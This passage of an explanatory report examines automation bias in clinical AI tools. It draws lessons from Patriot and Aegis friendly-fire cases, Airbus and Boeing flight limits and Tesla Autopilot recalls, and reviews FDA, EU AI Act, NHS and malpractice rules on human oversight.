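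If doctors stop opening an AI tool late in a shift, they avoid automation bias but lose a check on mistakes they make when tired. A hospital that tracks only average use would miss this drop. Logging the hour of each use would let it see the drop and respond by changing staffing or by asking the vendor to run the checks automatically, as Penda's second version did.

### Suspension and the loss of unaided skill

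Suspending a tool is the strongest response a hospital can make on its own. In the trial by Agweyu and colleagues, an independent board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the use of AI Consult. Researchers had to report every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours. Hospitals could copy this arrangement by deciding in advance who can switch a tool off and what finding would justify it.

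Even a well-run board will miss rare harms at first. If a tool seriously harmed one patient in 1,000, there would be a 37% chance that none of the first 1,000 patients was harmed. One extra case would also be hard to spot among the 27 hospital admissions and six deaths during the trial.

Suspending the tool also works only if clinicians can still do the work without it. AHRQ uses the term deskilling for when clinicians become less able to do a task independently after relying on automation for a long time. It adds that people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it. Doctors who use an ambient scribe may therefore remember less about a consultation, which would also make it harder for them to notice the scribe's errors.

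Agweyu and colleagues warn that sustained reliance on AI could erode skills, citing a 2025 observational study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. Penda's figures seem to show the opposite. Among officers with the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red for at least one part of the visit fell from 45% to 35%, while it stayed at 45–50% among the others. Korom and colleagues interpret this as officers learning to avoid common mistakes. But the tool did the scoring, and officers who had it also wrote longer notes, so they may partly have learned what it flags. They also still had the tool, so the figures do not show how well they would have worked without it.

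Diaz (2026) reported in *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* that, by late October 2026, hospitals were adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. To test these safeguards, a hospital has to observe clinicians working unaided. It could schedule sessions without the tool, but staff would know that it was off. Penda's software had a "shadow mode", which recorded what the AI would have advised without displaying it. With a similar feature, a hospital could hide the advice in a small random share of cases and compare clinicians' unaided decisions from year to year. Those patients would lose the AI's help, so the hospital would have to limit this to cases in which a missed warning could do little harm.

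## Organisations that ran similar automation with different results

A hospital that audits cases, coaches staff and suspends tools is relying on its organisation to make up for weaknesses in its software. The strongest case that organisation matters this much comes from the US military. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared the Army's Patriot air-defence system with the Navy's Aegis. They concluded that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways, and that choices about training, doctrine and procedure can build in automation bias.

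### Trust in Patriot, doubt about Aegis

Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, classify each one as hostile or not, and guide interceptor missiles towards targets. The crew makes the decisions in the manual settings, but in the most automatic settings the systems fire unless someone stops them.

The table combines the account by Kahn and colleagues with one by John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who worked on Patriot for over 35 years. Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reviews the Army's attention to human performance as the system developed.

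| | Army, Patriot | Navy, Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Operating policy | Automatic firing mode by default (2002 guidance) | Preference for human decisions |
| Training | Routine drills and trust in the software | Warning that identification equipment may fail (1991 manual) |
| Crew | Two people in a van, often inexperienced | Several qualified officers and sailors |
| Responsibility | The crew's in name, largely the software's in practice | Explicitly the crew's |

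The Army's trust in Patriot grew after the 1991 Gulf War, when it regarded the system as a success against Iraqi missiles. Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that the Army then reduced crews' training and experience. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it was tracking, but operator training did not cover this. Hawley quotes a description of the resulting culture as "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

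Patriot crews who trusted the software were therefore doing what the Army had taught them. Training can create automation bias as well as reduce it. A hospital could make the same mistake with an induction course that stresses a tool's accuracy and omits its known faults.

### Two aircraft shot down in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. In a third friendly-fire incident, a US pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, probably with complete success.

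Two of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units (18%) hit friendly aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly flight in 20,000. Because there were so many friendly flights, even this tiny error rate accounted for a large share of the engagements. A confidence signal has the same problem when wrong outputs are rare, because a low rate of false alarms can still make up a large share of all alarms.

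The British inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, covered weapons from around the world, and the Tornado matched them as it descended towards its base in Kuwait. The aircraft's identification system, which answers a coded radio signal to show that the aircraft is friendly, had failed without warning the crew. The battery had not loaded a second type of identification code. The battery also had only a limited picture of the surrounding airspace because its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States.

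The battery's crew followed the rules of engagement. The inquiry estimated that they had about a minute to decide, though Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. If they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the software to reclassify it.

Six of the eight factors concerned rules, training, planning or communications, which supports the case for organisational controls. The other two concerned the software's criteria and the aircraft's equipment, but they may have mattered more than their number suggests. The inquiry concluded that a working reply from the aircraft would have prevented the launch by itself. The British recommendations included an organisational control, checking the identification system after every take-off, and an interface control, a cockpit warning for every way the system could fail.

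### A procedure added to an unchanged product

After the loss of the Tornado, the Army tried a compensatory control. Units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could take a second look before anything fired, but left the software in automatic mode.

As Hawley describes it, radar interference then created a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them, but did not know or had forgotten that the battalion's batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and its interceptor found no ballistic missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

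The standby rule depended on someone remembering, under pressure, how the software would respond to an order. Software that kept "ready" separate from "fire", or required confirmation, would have dealt with that problem directly. A hospital that adds a sign-off step to an AI tool should likewise test what the software does when someone signs off.

The Air Force, which had operational control, then withdrew the Patriot units' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Patriot launched no more missiles in that war. But the rule worked partly because no more ballistic missiles came, as they often arrive too quickly for units to get permission to fire.

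The Defense Science Board blamed both organisational and technical problems. It found that the identification equipment performed very poorly, that air-defence units lacked a shared picture, and that Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software were poorly suited to the conditions. It wanted operators to have more control, and expected this to require changes to software and displays as well as training.

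### Does Aegis show that the Navy's way is safer?

Aegis crews can activate separate automatic functions for checking, identifying and removing contacts. But Hawley describes Patriot's automatic mode as mostly all or nothing, with few points at which operators could influence a decision. Some of the difference that Kahn and colleagues attribute to the two services may therefore come from the systems themselves. The missions also differed, because Patriot's main task in Iraq was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave little time for discussion.

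The Navy also made a much deadlier error in 1988, when the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues report that Aegis correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing, while the crew reported a military aircraft descending. The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and an Iraqi jet had struck another US ship a year earlier. The Vincennes crew rejected correct information, the opposite of what happened with Patriot, so a general lesson in distrusting automation would not have helped them.

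The Navy's 1991 manual is weak evidence about that crew's training, because it appeared three years later. Under the manual, a crew that was short of time also had to assume that a contact was an enemy if it did not send the correct identification reply. The Tornado sent no reply. Doubting the equipment therefore does not necessarily make a crew more cautious about firing.

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that an investigation found the ship's data link and identification system had been failing for weeks. The crew nevertheless acted on an "expectation and false belief" that both were working. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the error to too little joint training and a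 lack of both cohesion across the group and "forceful backup", meaning colleagues stepping in to correct a mistake. These findings support the view that organisation matters, but also show how the Navy's tradition of human judgement can fail.

The cases described by Kahn and colleagues show that an organisation can influence which way its crews err. Kahn and colleagues do not compare the systems' error rates per engagement, so the cases cannot show which service was safer.

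The Army later came closer to a test when it copied part of the Navy's arrangement, adding a coordination centre to the Patriot battalion command post, similar to the combat information centre on an Aegis ship. It tried the centre in 2006 together with new software. Training for the trial fell short of its goals, and Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents like those of 2003 were still too frequent. The trial could not separate the effects of the centre, the software and the poor training. It does suggest that adding people to a room is not enough to copy a safer organisation, which fits Skitka's finding that students in pairs made as many errors as students working alone.

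### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

Kahn and colleagues also compare two design philosophies that resemble hard stops and dismissible alerts. Airbus aircraft have hard limits, which prevent manoeuvres that would damage the aircraft or cause a loss of control. Boeing aircraft have soft limits, which warn the pilot but allow an override.

Aircraft from both makers have good safety records, which suggests that either approach can work. But software can check a flight limit or a maximum drug dose in a way that it cannot check a diagnosis. Pilots also receive extensive training and usually fly only one type of aircraft, so they know which kind of limit to expect.

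The Boeing 737 Max had failures of both communication and design. Boeing added software called MCAS to help prevent stalls, and two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Pilots could override MCAS, but Boeing had not explained the change well. Kahn and colleagues emphasise this poor communication, but better communication would not have stopped the software from activating wrongly. US investigators also found that pilots did not respond to unintended activation as Boeing had assumed when it rated the hazard. A vendor makes a similar assumption if it accepts a known error rate because it expects clinicians to review every output.

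In 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings on Air France Flight 447, an Airbus, and the autopilot shut off. The crew's actions then stalled the aircraft, a flurry of alerts made it hard to recognise what was happening, and the plane crashed. Critics suspected that Airbus's protections had also left pilots out of practice. Hard stops in clinical software could cause the same deskilling.

### Tesla's warnings to drivers

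Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to supervise it. No employer trains or checks most of these drivers, and they can learn about a new feature from the release notes for a software update.

People who knew how Tesla's Autopilot should be used did not always use it that way. In 2016 Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, wrote in an email that he had missed exits while absorbed in emails or calls, and acknowledged that this was "not a recommended use". Within weeks, another driver died after Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. Kahn and colleagues report that this driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to hold the wheel.

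After reviewing 956 crashes, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), criticised the systems Tesla used to keep drivers engaged and described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do (The Washington Times, 2024). NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) counts at least 13 fatal crashes in which "foreseeable driver misuse" apparently played a role. A manufacturer can be expected to design for misuse that is foreseeable.

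Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 and changed their software. The update mostly strengthened warnings. It made alerts more prominent and added checks when the driver turned on automatic steering. It also suspended the feature, which was closer to a forcing function, but only for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

The update reached far more people than a course could. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, had received it by January 2026. It is less clear whether the update worked. In April 2024 NHTSA began examining whether the fix was adequate, citing crashes in updated cars and its own preliminary tests. Owners had to opt in to part of the fix, and drivers could easily reverse that part.

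Regulators were still investigating Tesla in 2026. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) concerns Full Self-Driving, a more capable system that drivers must also supervise, and its failure to detect poor visibility and warn the driver appropriately. In March, NHTSA moved the inquiry to a stage that typically precedes a recall and widened it to about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026). In September, Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reported that a lawmaker wanted the agency to act on misuse of both systems. In November, Hill and Parkinson's *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (2026) described new, partly redacted federal filings.

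The Tesla case is mainly evidence against relying on warnings that people can ignore. It cannot show whether training would have worked better, because the drivers received none. The crash counts also cannot establish whether the 2023 update reduced the risk, because they do not show how far the cars had driven or whether the software caused each crash.

### What hospitals can borrow

The easiest lesson for a hospital to apply is to tell clinicians about a tool's known faults, which the Army failed to do with Patriot operators. The hospital could ask each vendor for a list of errors found in testing and use it in training. Since 2003 the Army has taught Patriot trainees to question how the system classifies targets. Hawley thinks the acceptance that Patriot can be wrong is perhaps the most important change.

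Clinicians also have some advantages over a Patriot crew. Most have more than a minute to decide, and an endocrinologist who doubts an AI flag can often check an earlier scan or ask a colleague. The battery that shot down the Tornado had little access to a second source. Hospitals can preserve these advantages by making records easy to reach and giving clinicians enough time to read them.

Other military methods are harder for hospitals to copy, because a military crew can drill together under one command, while hospital staff rotate between departments and work with different colleagues on each shift. Even the armed forces struggle to keep people and units together. Hawley wrote in 2017 that Patriot operators still moved on before they became fully proficient, and the Gettysburg spent nearly 60% of its time under way apart from its aircraft carrier. A hospital whose junior doctors change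 departments every four months would have to repeat its training three times a year to reach each new group.

Clinicians also use tools from many vendors. A doctor might work with prescribing software that blocks dangerous orders, an imaging tool that only warns, and a scribe that does neither. Unlike a pilot who flies one type of aircraft, the doctor can't rely on a single set of habits. A hospital could reduce the confusion by requiring new products to signal doubt in the same way, but it would have to set that requirement when buying them.

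Clinicians rarely rehearse AI failures. A hospital that already runs simulated emergencies could add a wrong AI output to some of them at little extra cost. These rehearsals would have limits, because Patriot crews still made errors like those of 2003 whenever tests departed from the script. The Army had far more influence over Patriot's design than a hospital has over a product it shares with hundreds of other customers, yet it took Patriot to war with a classification fault that the Army's own tests had found.

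## What law and standards require of manufacturers, hospitals and clinicians

Hospitals have the most influence over a product before they buy it, when they can choose another vendor or make a feature a condition of the sale. After signing the contract, they can usually change only the settings the vendor provides.

### Who can apply which control

| Control | Manufacturer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
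| Hide the AI's marks until the radiologist saves a reading | Builds the feature | Can switch it on if the product has it |
| Withhold doubtful outputs | Builds the feature and sets the threshold | May be able to adjust the threshold |
| Record what the clinician saw | Builds the log | Keeps and reviews the log |
| Train staff | Supplies instructions and a list of known faults | Runs the course and frees staff to attend |
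| Set workloads, second readings and sign-off rules | No direct control | Decides |
| Stop using the tool | Can withdraw it from sale | Can suspend it locally |

An individual clinician controls even less. A radiologist can look more closely at a scan or reject a mark made by the software, but cannot change when the mark appears or how many scans are waiting.

Once a hospital has bought a product, governance may be the only control it can still apply. That explains why hospitals rely on governance, but it does not mean governance is as safe as a better product.

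Hospitals can use purchasing, a governance measure, to obtain interface controls. A hospital could refuse to buy an imaging tool unless the tool can delay its output, record what each clinician saw and run in the background without displaying advice. It could also require the vendor to disclose error rates for different groups of patients and to give notice of updates. One hospital among hundreds of customers may not get all this, but hospitals that buy together have a better chance.

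### How US law treats advice that clinicians can check

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from the legal definition of a medical device, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). To qualify, software has to meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings.
2. It works with ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and clinical guidelines.
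3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on them.

An AI tool that flags a thyroid nodule on ultrasound fails the first criterion, so it is a device. Software that suggests diagnoses from a written case history might meet all four.

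The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. Critics had argued that the 2022 version went beyond the law and held back innovation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Law firms disagreed about how much had changed. McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) described a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without FDA review. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) described a significant shift, while Cooley called the updates incremental. Faegre Drinker (2026) emphasised a "heightened focus" on independent review as a way to reduce automation bias.

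The two texts settle most of this disagreement. The table compares the 2022 version, as transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, with FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The agency reissued the 2026 version on 29 January with a minor correction.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Software that gives a single recommendation | Device | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
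| Risk score for a specific disease | Device | The same leniency for some longer-term risks, but not for the risk of a heart attack or similar event within 24 hours |
| Software for urgent decisions | Device | Device |
| Stated causes of automation bias | Single answers and urgency | Urgency |
| Information for clinicians | Inputs, method, data, test results and gaps in the patient's information | Much the same, with the most relevant information first |

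The FDA therefore intends to oversee fewer products, but it still wants vendors to explain nearly everything it did before. McDermott and Faegre Drinker each emphasised one half of the change. The guidance is not binding, so vendors can meet the law in another way.

In 2022 the FDA warned that clinicians are more likely to accept a single answer uncritically than one from a list, but the new version of its guidance omits this warning. Research gives the warning only limited support, since medical students in Wuhan were about equally accurate with one recommendation and with two options and their probabilities. But one of the FDA's examples of the new exception is software that may offer a single diagnosis when the alternatives are "highly improbable", and the software itself may have to estimate those probabilities. If it gives a wrong diagnosis a high probability, the clinician will see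 only that diagnosis, with no alternative to prompt doubt.

The FDA still treats software for urgent decisions as a device because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the advice. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is therefore a device even if it uses only information from the patient's record. The FDA's reasoning fits the experiment in which pathology experts moved further towards an AI's estimates under a time limit.

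The FDA wants clinicians who use software outside device regulation to know which patients the software is for, what information it used, how the developer built and tested it, and whether any of the patient's data were missing. One example in the guidance is software that recommends follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer has told users that the algorithm learned from 100,000 cases at 10 sites, but not how those cases were distributed by site, breast density or ethnicity. Users also can't see which facts about the patient most influenced the recommendation. The FDA would treat this product as a device because clinicians can't independently review its advice. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to disclose more, since doing so can sometimes keep their software outside device regulation.

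But the test requires only that clinicians be able to review the advice, not that they do so. Vendors may also put much of the information in the labelling, where a busy doctor is unlikely to read it. Even a doctor who opens the labelling may look at it without taking it in, as some of the Berlin students did. Software can therefore meet the legal criteria and still produce automation bias.

### What remains for US hospitals

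When software falls outside device regulation, a hospital cannot rely on the FDA to have reviewed it. The hospital can still use the FDA's list as a questionnaire for vendors and test the product on its own patients before clinicians see the output. Device status alone does not require a hard stop or a delayed display, so a hospital should not assume that a regulated device has either feature.

The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group that includes health systems and technology companies, published voluntary guidance on the responsible use of AI in September 2025. It covers seven areas: governance policies, patient privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training. Nearly all of these are hospital practices rather than features of the product. Assessing risk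 before purchase could lead a hospital to reject a poor interface, but a hospital could address all seven areas and still use a tool that shows its answer first and doesn't indicate uncertainty.

### The EU AI Act and its postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop AI systems or sell them under their own name, and deployers, who use them professionally. A hospital is normally a deployer. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act in July 2026. It rewrote the duty on AI literacy and postponed the rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes many AI medical devices.

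| | Who has the duty | Main duty | Applies to AI medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | Providers and deployers | Support staff in developing AI literacy | Now |
| Article 14 | Providers | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | From 2 August 2028 |
| Article 26 | Deployers | Assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems, and monitor their use | From 2 August 2028 |

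For high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as emergency patient triage, Articles 14 and 26 apply from 2 December 2027.

As of December 2026, the AI Act requires a hospital to take measures to train its staff on AI but doesn't yet require the manufacturer to design for human oversight. Safety engineers would put design before training. Existing medical device law partly fills the gap, because it already requires manufacturers to reduce risks through design before relying on warnings.

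The training duty is also modest. The old wording, quoted in Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 4 AI Literacy Deployer Obligations 2026*, required organisations to take measures to ensure "to their best extent" a sufficient level of AI literacy. The new wording requires them to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and they need not guarantee any particular person's level. The old duty already depended on best efforts, so *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the amendments, overstates the change when it describes a move from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Still, a hospital could now comply by running a suitable course, without showing that the course changed how often clinicians accept wrong outputs.

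The July amendments did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and reject its output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection firm, the system must enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency.

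Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the Act as requiring providers to enable awareness of automation bias, which is different from requiring them to reduce it. Awareness is a weak target, because explaining the bias to Skitka's student participants only partly protected them. A provider might try to comply by doing even less, such as adding a paragraph to the manual or an on-screen notice like Skitka's "Verify" prompt, which was ineffective.

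Article 14 also lets providers achieve oversight through measures built into the product, measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. On its own, this would let a provider leave much of the oversight to hospital policy, but Article 9 requires providers to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible before relying on information and training. Whether the Act produces better interfaces will depend largely on how strictly authorities read the two articles together.

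Under Article 26, hospitals must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This requires more than a training course, because a doctor who has no time to check the tool's output or fears criticism for overriding it arguably lacks support or authority. Hospitals must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk.

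Even after August 2028, many hospitals may use products that Article 14 does not cover. A provider that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before that date can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules, as long as the design does not change significantly. A hospital could therefore buy a new copy of an old design in 2029. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, which may protect some public hospitals sooner than private ones.

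The design duty could also shrink. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit some of the Act's requirements. It can limit Article 14, but not Article 26. Manufacturers had wanted to meet the high-risk requirements through medical device law alone, according to their trade association, MedTech Europe (*AI Act deal lands*, 2026). The Commission has proposed something close to this. Under that proposal, Osborne Clarke writes, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to AI medical devices. Whether patients would lose protection would depend on what the revised device law required of the interface.

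A hospital can also become a provider, for example by turning a general-purpose chatbot into a diagnostic tool. Once the high-risk rules apply, the hospital will be responsible for the design duties itself. The original provider will have to help by sharing technical documents, known limitations and ways the system fails, and by giving access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system.

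### England's paired safety standards

England has two linked standards for health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that use their products. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, manufacturers must manage clinical risks, keep safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. Hospitals and GP practices must assess and manage the risks that arise when they introduce and use the product.

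The main link between the two is the hazard log, which lists the ways the software could harm patients and the controls for each. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, part of its purchasing terms, requires suppliers to provide a log good enough for buyers to make an informed risk assessment. According to NHS advice, a manufacturer that has followed ISO 14971 still has to follow DCB0129.

For a tool that summarises hospital letters, one entry in the log might describe a reviewer filing a diagnosis that the tool invented. If the only control listed is that users must check every summary, the manufacturer has left the GP practice to deal with the problem. The practice could ask for software that compares the summary with the letter, or decide not to buy the tool. The two standards can therefore expose a weak design before it reaches patients, if someone at the practice reads the log critically and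 has the authority to refuse the tool.

NHS England calls these standards mandatory, but the legal duty on health organisations is still only to "have regard" to them. Parliament has since created stronger powers. A duty to comply with revised standards took effect in July 2025 and was extended to IT suppliers in February 2026. NHS England expects future versions of the standards to use these powers, but the current versions date from 2018, before these powers existed.

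Both standards also predate most of the AI tools now in use. In 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, health organisations and safety officers. All the groups identified gaps, including in AI governance, and participants consistently considered the arrangements for checking compliance insufficient. A public consultation on both standards closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England planned to publish a response before revising them.

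HTN's *Digital Technology Assessment Criteria refreshed* (2026) reports that a shorter assessment form for digital tools came into use in April. Suppliers no longer have to name a clinical safety officer who has taken the NHS's own training. The shorter form may bring useful products to patients sooner, but it also relies more on buyers to examine the safety documents closely.

### Liability for overruling the AI

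The threat of a lawsuit can also influence whether clinicians follow AI. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026, Axios) describes experiments by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues, published in *NEJM AI*. Mock jurors considered two malpractice claims against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a CT scan. In one, a brain bleed caused irreversible damage, and in the other, the patient died of lung cancer.

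The researchers varied whether an AI had agreed with the radiologist. When the AI had flagged an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the patient in the brain case and 78.7% in the cancer case. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake.

The jurors may have been reasonable, since a correct warning gives a radiologist a reason to look again, and ignoring it may be careless. But jurors mostly hear about disagreements in which the AI was right, because a patient has no reason to sue when a radiologist rejects a false flag and spares them an unnecessary operation.

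Fear of lawsuits could undermine a policy of independent judgement. Suppose a hospital requires radiologists to record their own reading before they see the AI's marks. A radiologist records "no bleed", the AI flags one, and the radiologist looks again and keeps the original reading. If that reading is wrong, the patient's lawyer has a dated record of the disagreement. A radiologist who expects this may order another scan or change the reading to match the AI. Software that makes radiologists record their reading first would have the same problem, because it creates the same record.

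When the AI marks nothing, by contrast, agreeing with it gives radiologists some legal cover if both are wrong. They therefore have less reason to search the unmarked areas, where omission errors occur. Bernstein also worries about defensive medicine, in which clinicians order extra scans and tests mainly to protect themselves.

Two measures might reduce the radiologist's legal risk. The first is to tell jurors the AI's error rate, since fewer jurors ruled against the radiologist when they learned it. A hospital can supply that figure in court only if the vendor discloses it or the hospital has measured it, which is another reason to require disclosure in the contract. The second is to double-check AI results, which Bernstein and colleagues found could reduce the risk. A hospital could require a second look whenever the radiologist and the AI disagree, along with a short note of the reasons.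 If they disagreed on eight of 100 scans a day and each second look and note took three minutes, the extra work would take 24 minutes a day. Without that time in the schedule, radiologists could fail to follow the rule, and lawyers could use that against them.

The experiments used simulated cases, and real trials include expert witnesses and longer arguments. Courts have set few precedents on AI and malpractice, so nobody yet knows how closely real verdicts will follow the mock ones. But fear of liability can change a doctor's behaviour before any court has ruled.

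Bettelheim also cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University, who wrote in 2025 that people consistently consider physicians more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. Yet physicians have the least control over the product. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. The association also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

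Vendors control the interface, so moving some of the cost to them would give them more reason to improve it. But an unconditional liability shield for clinicians would also protect a doctor who accepted every AI output without reading it. Lawmakers could limit the shield to clinicians who checked the available evidence and recorded their reasons, whether they followed the AI or overruled it.
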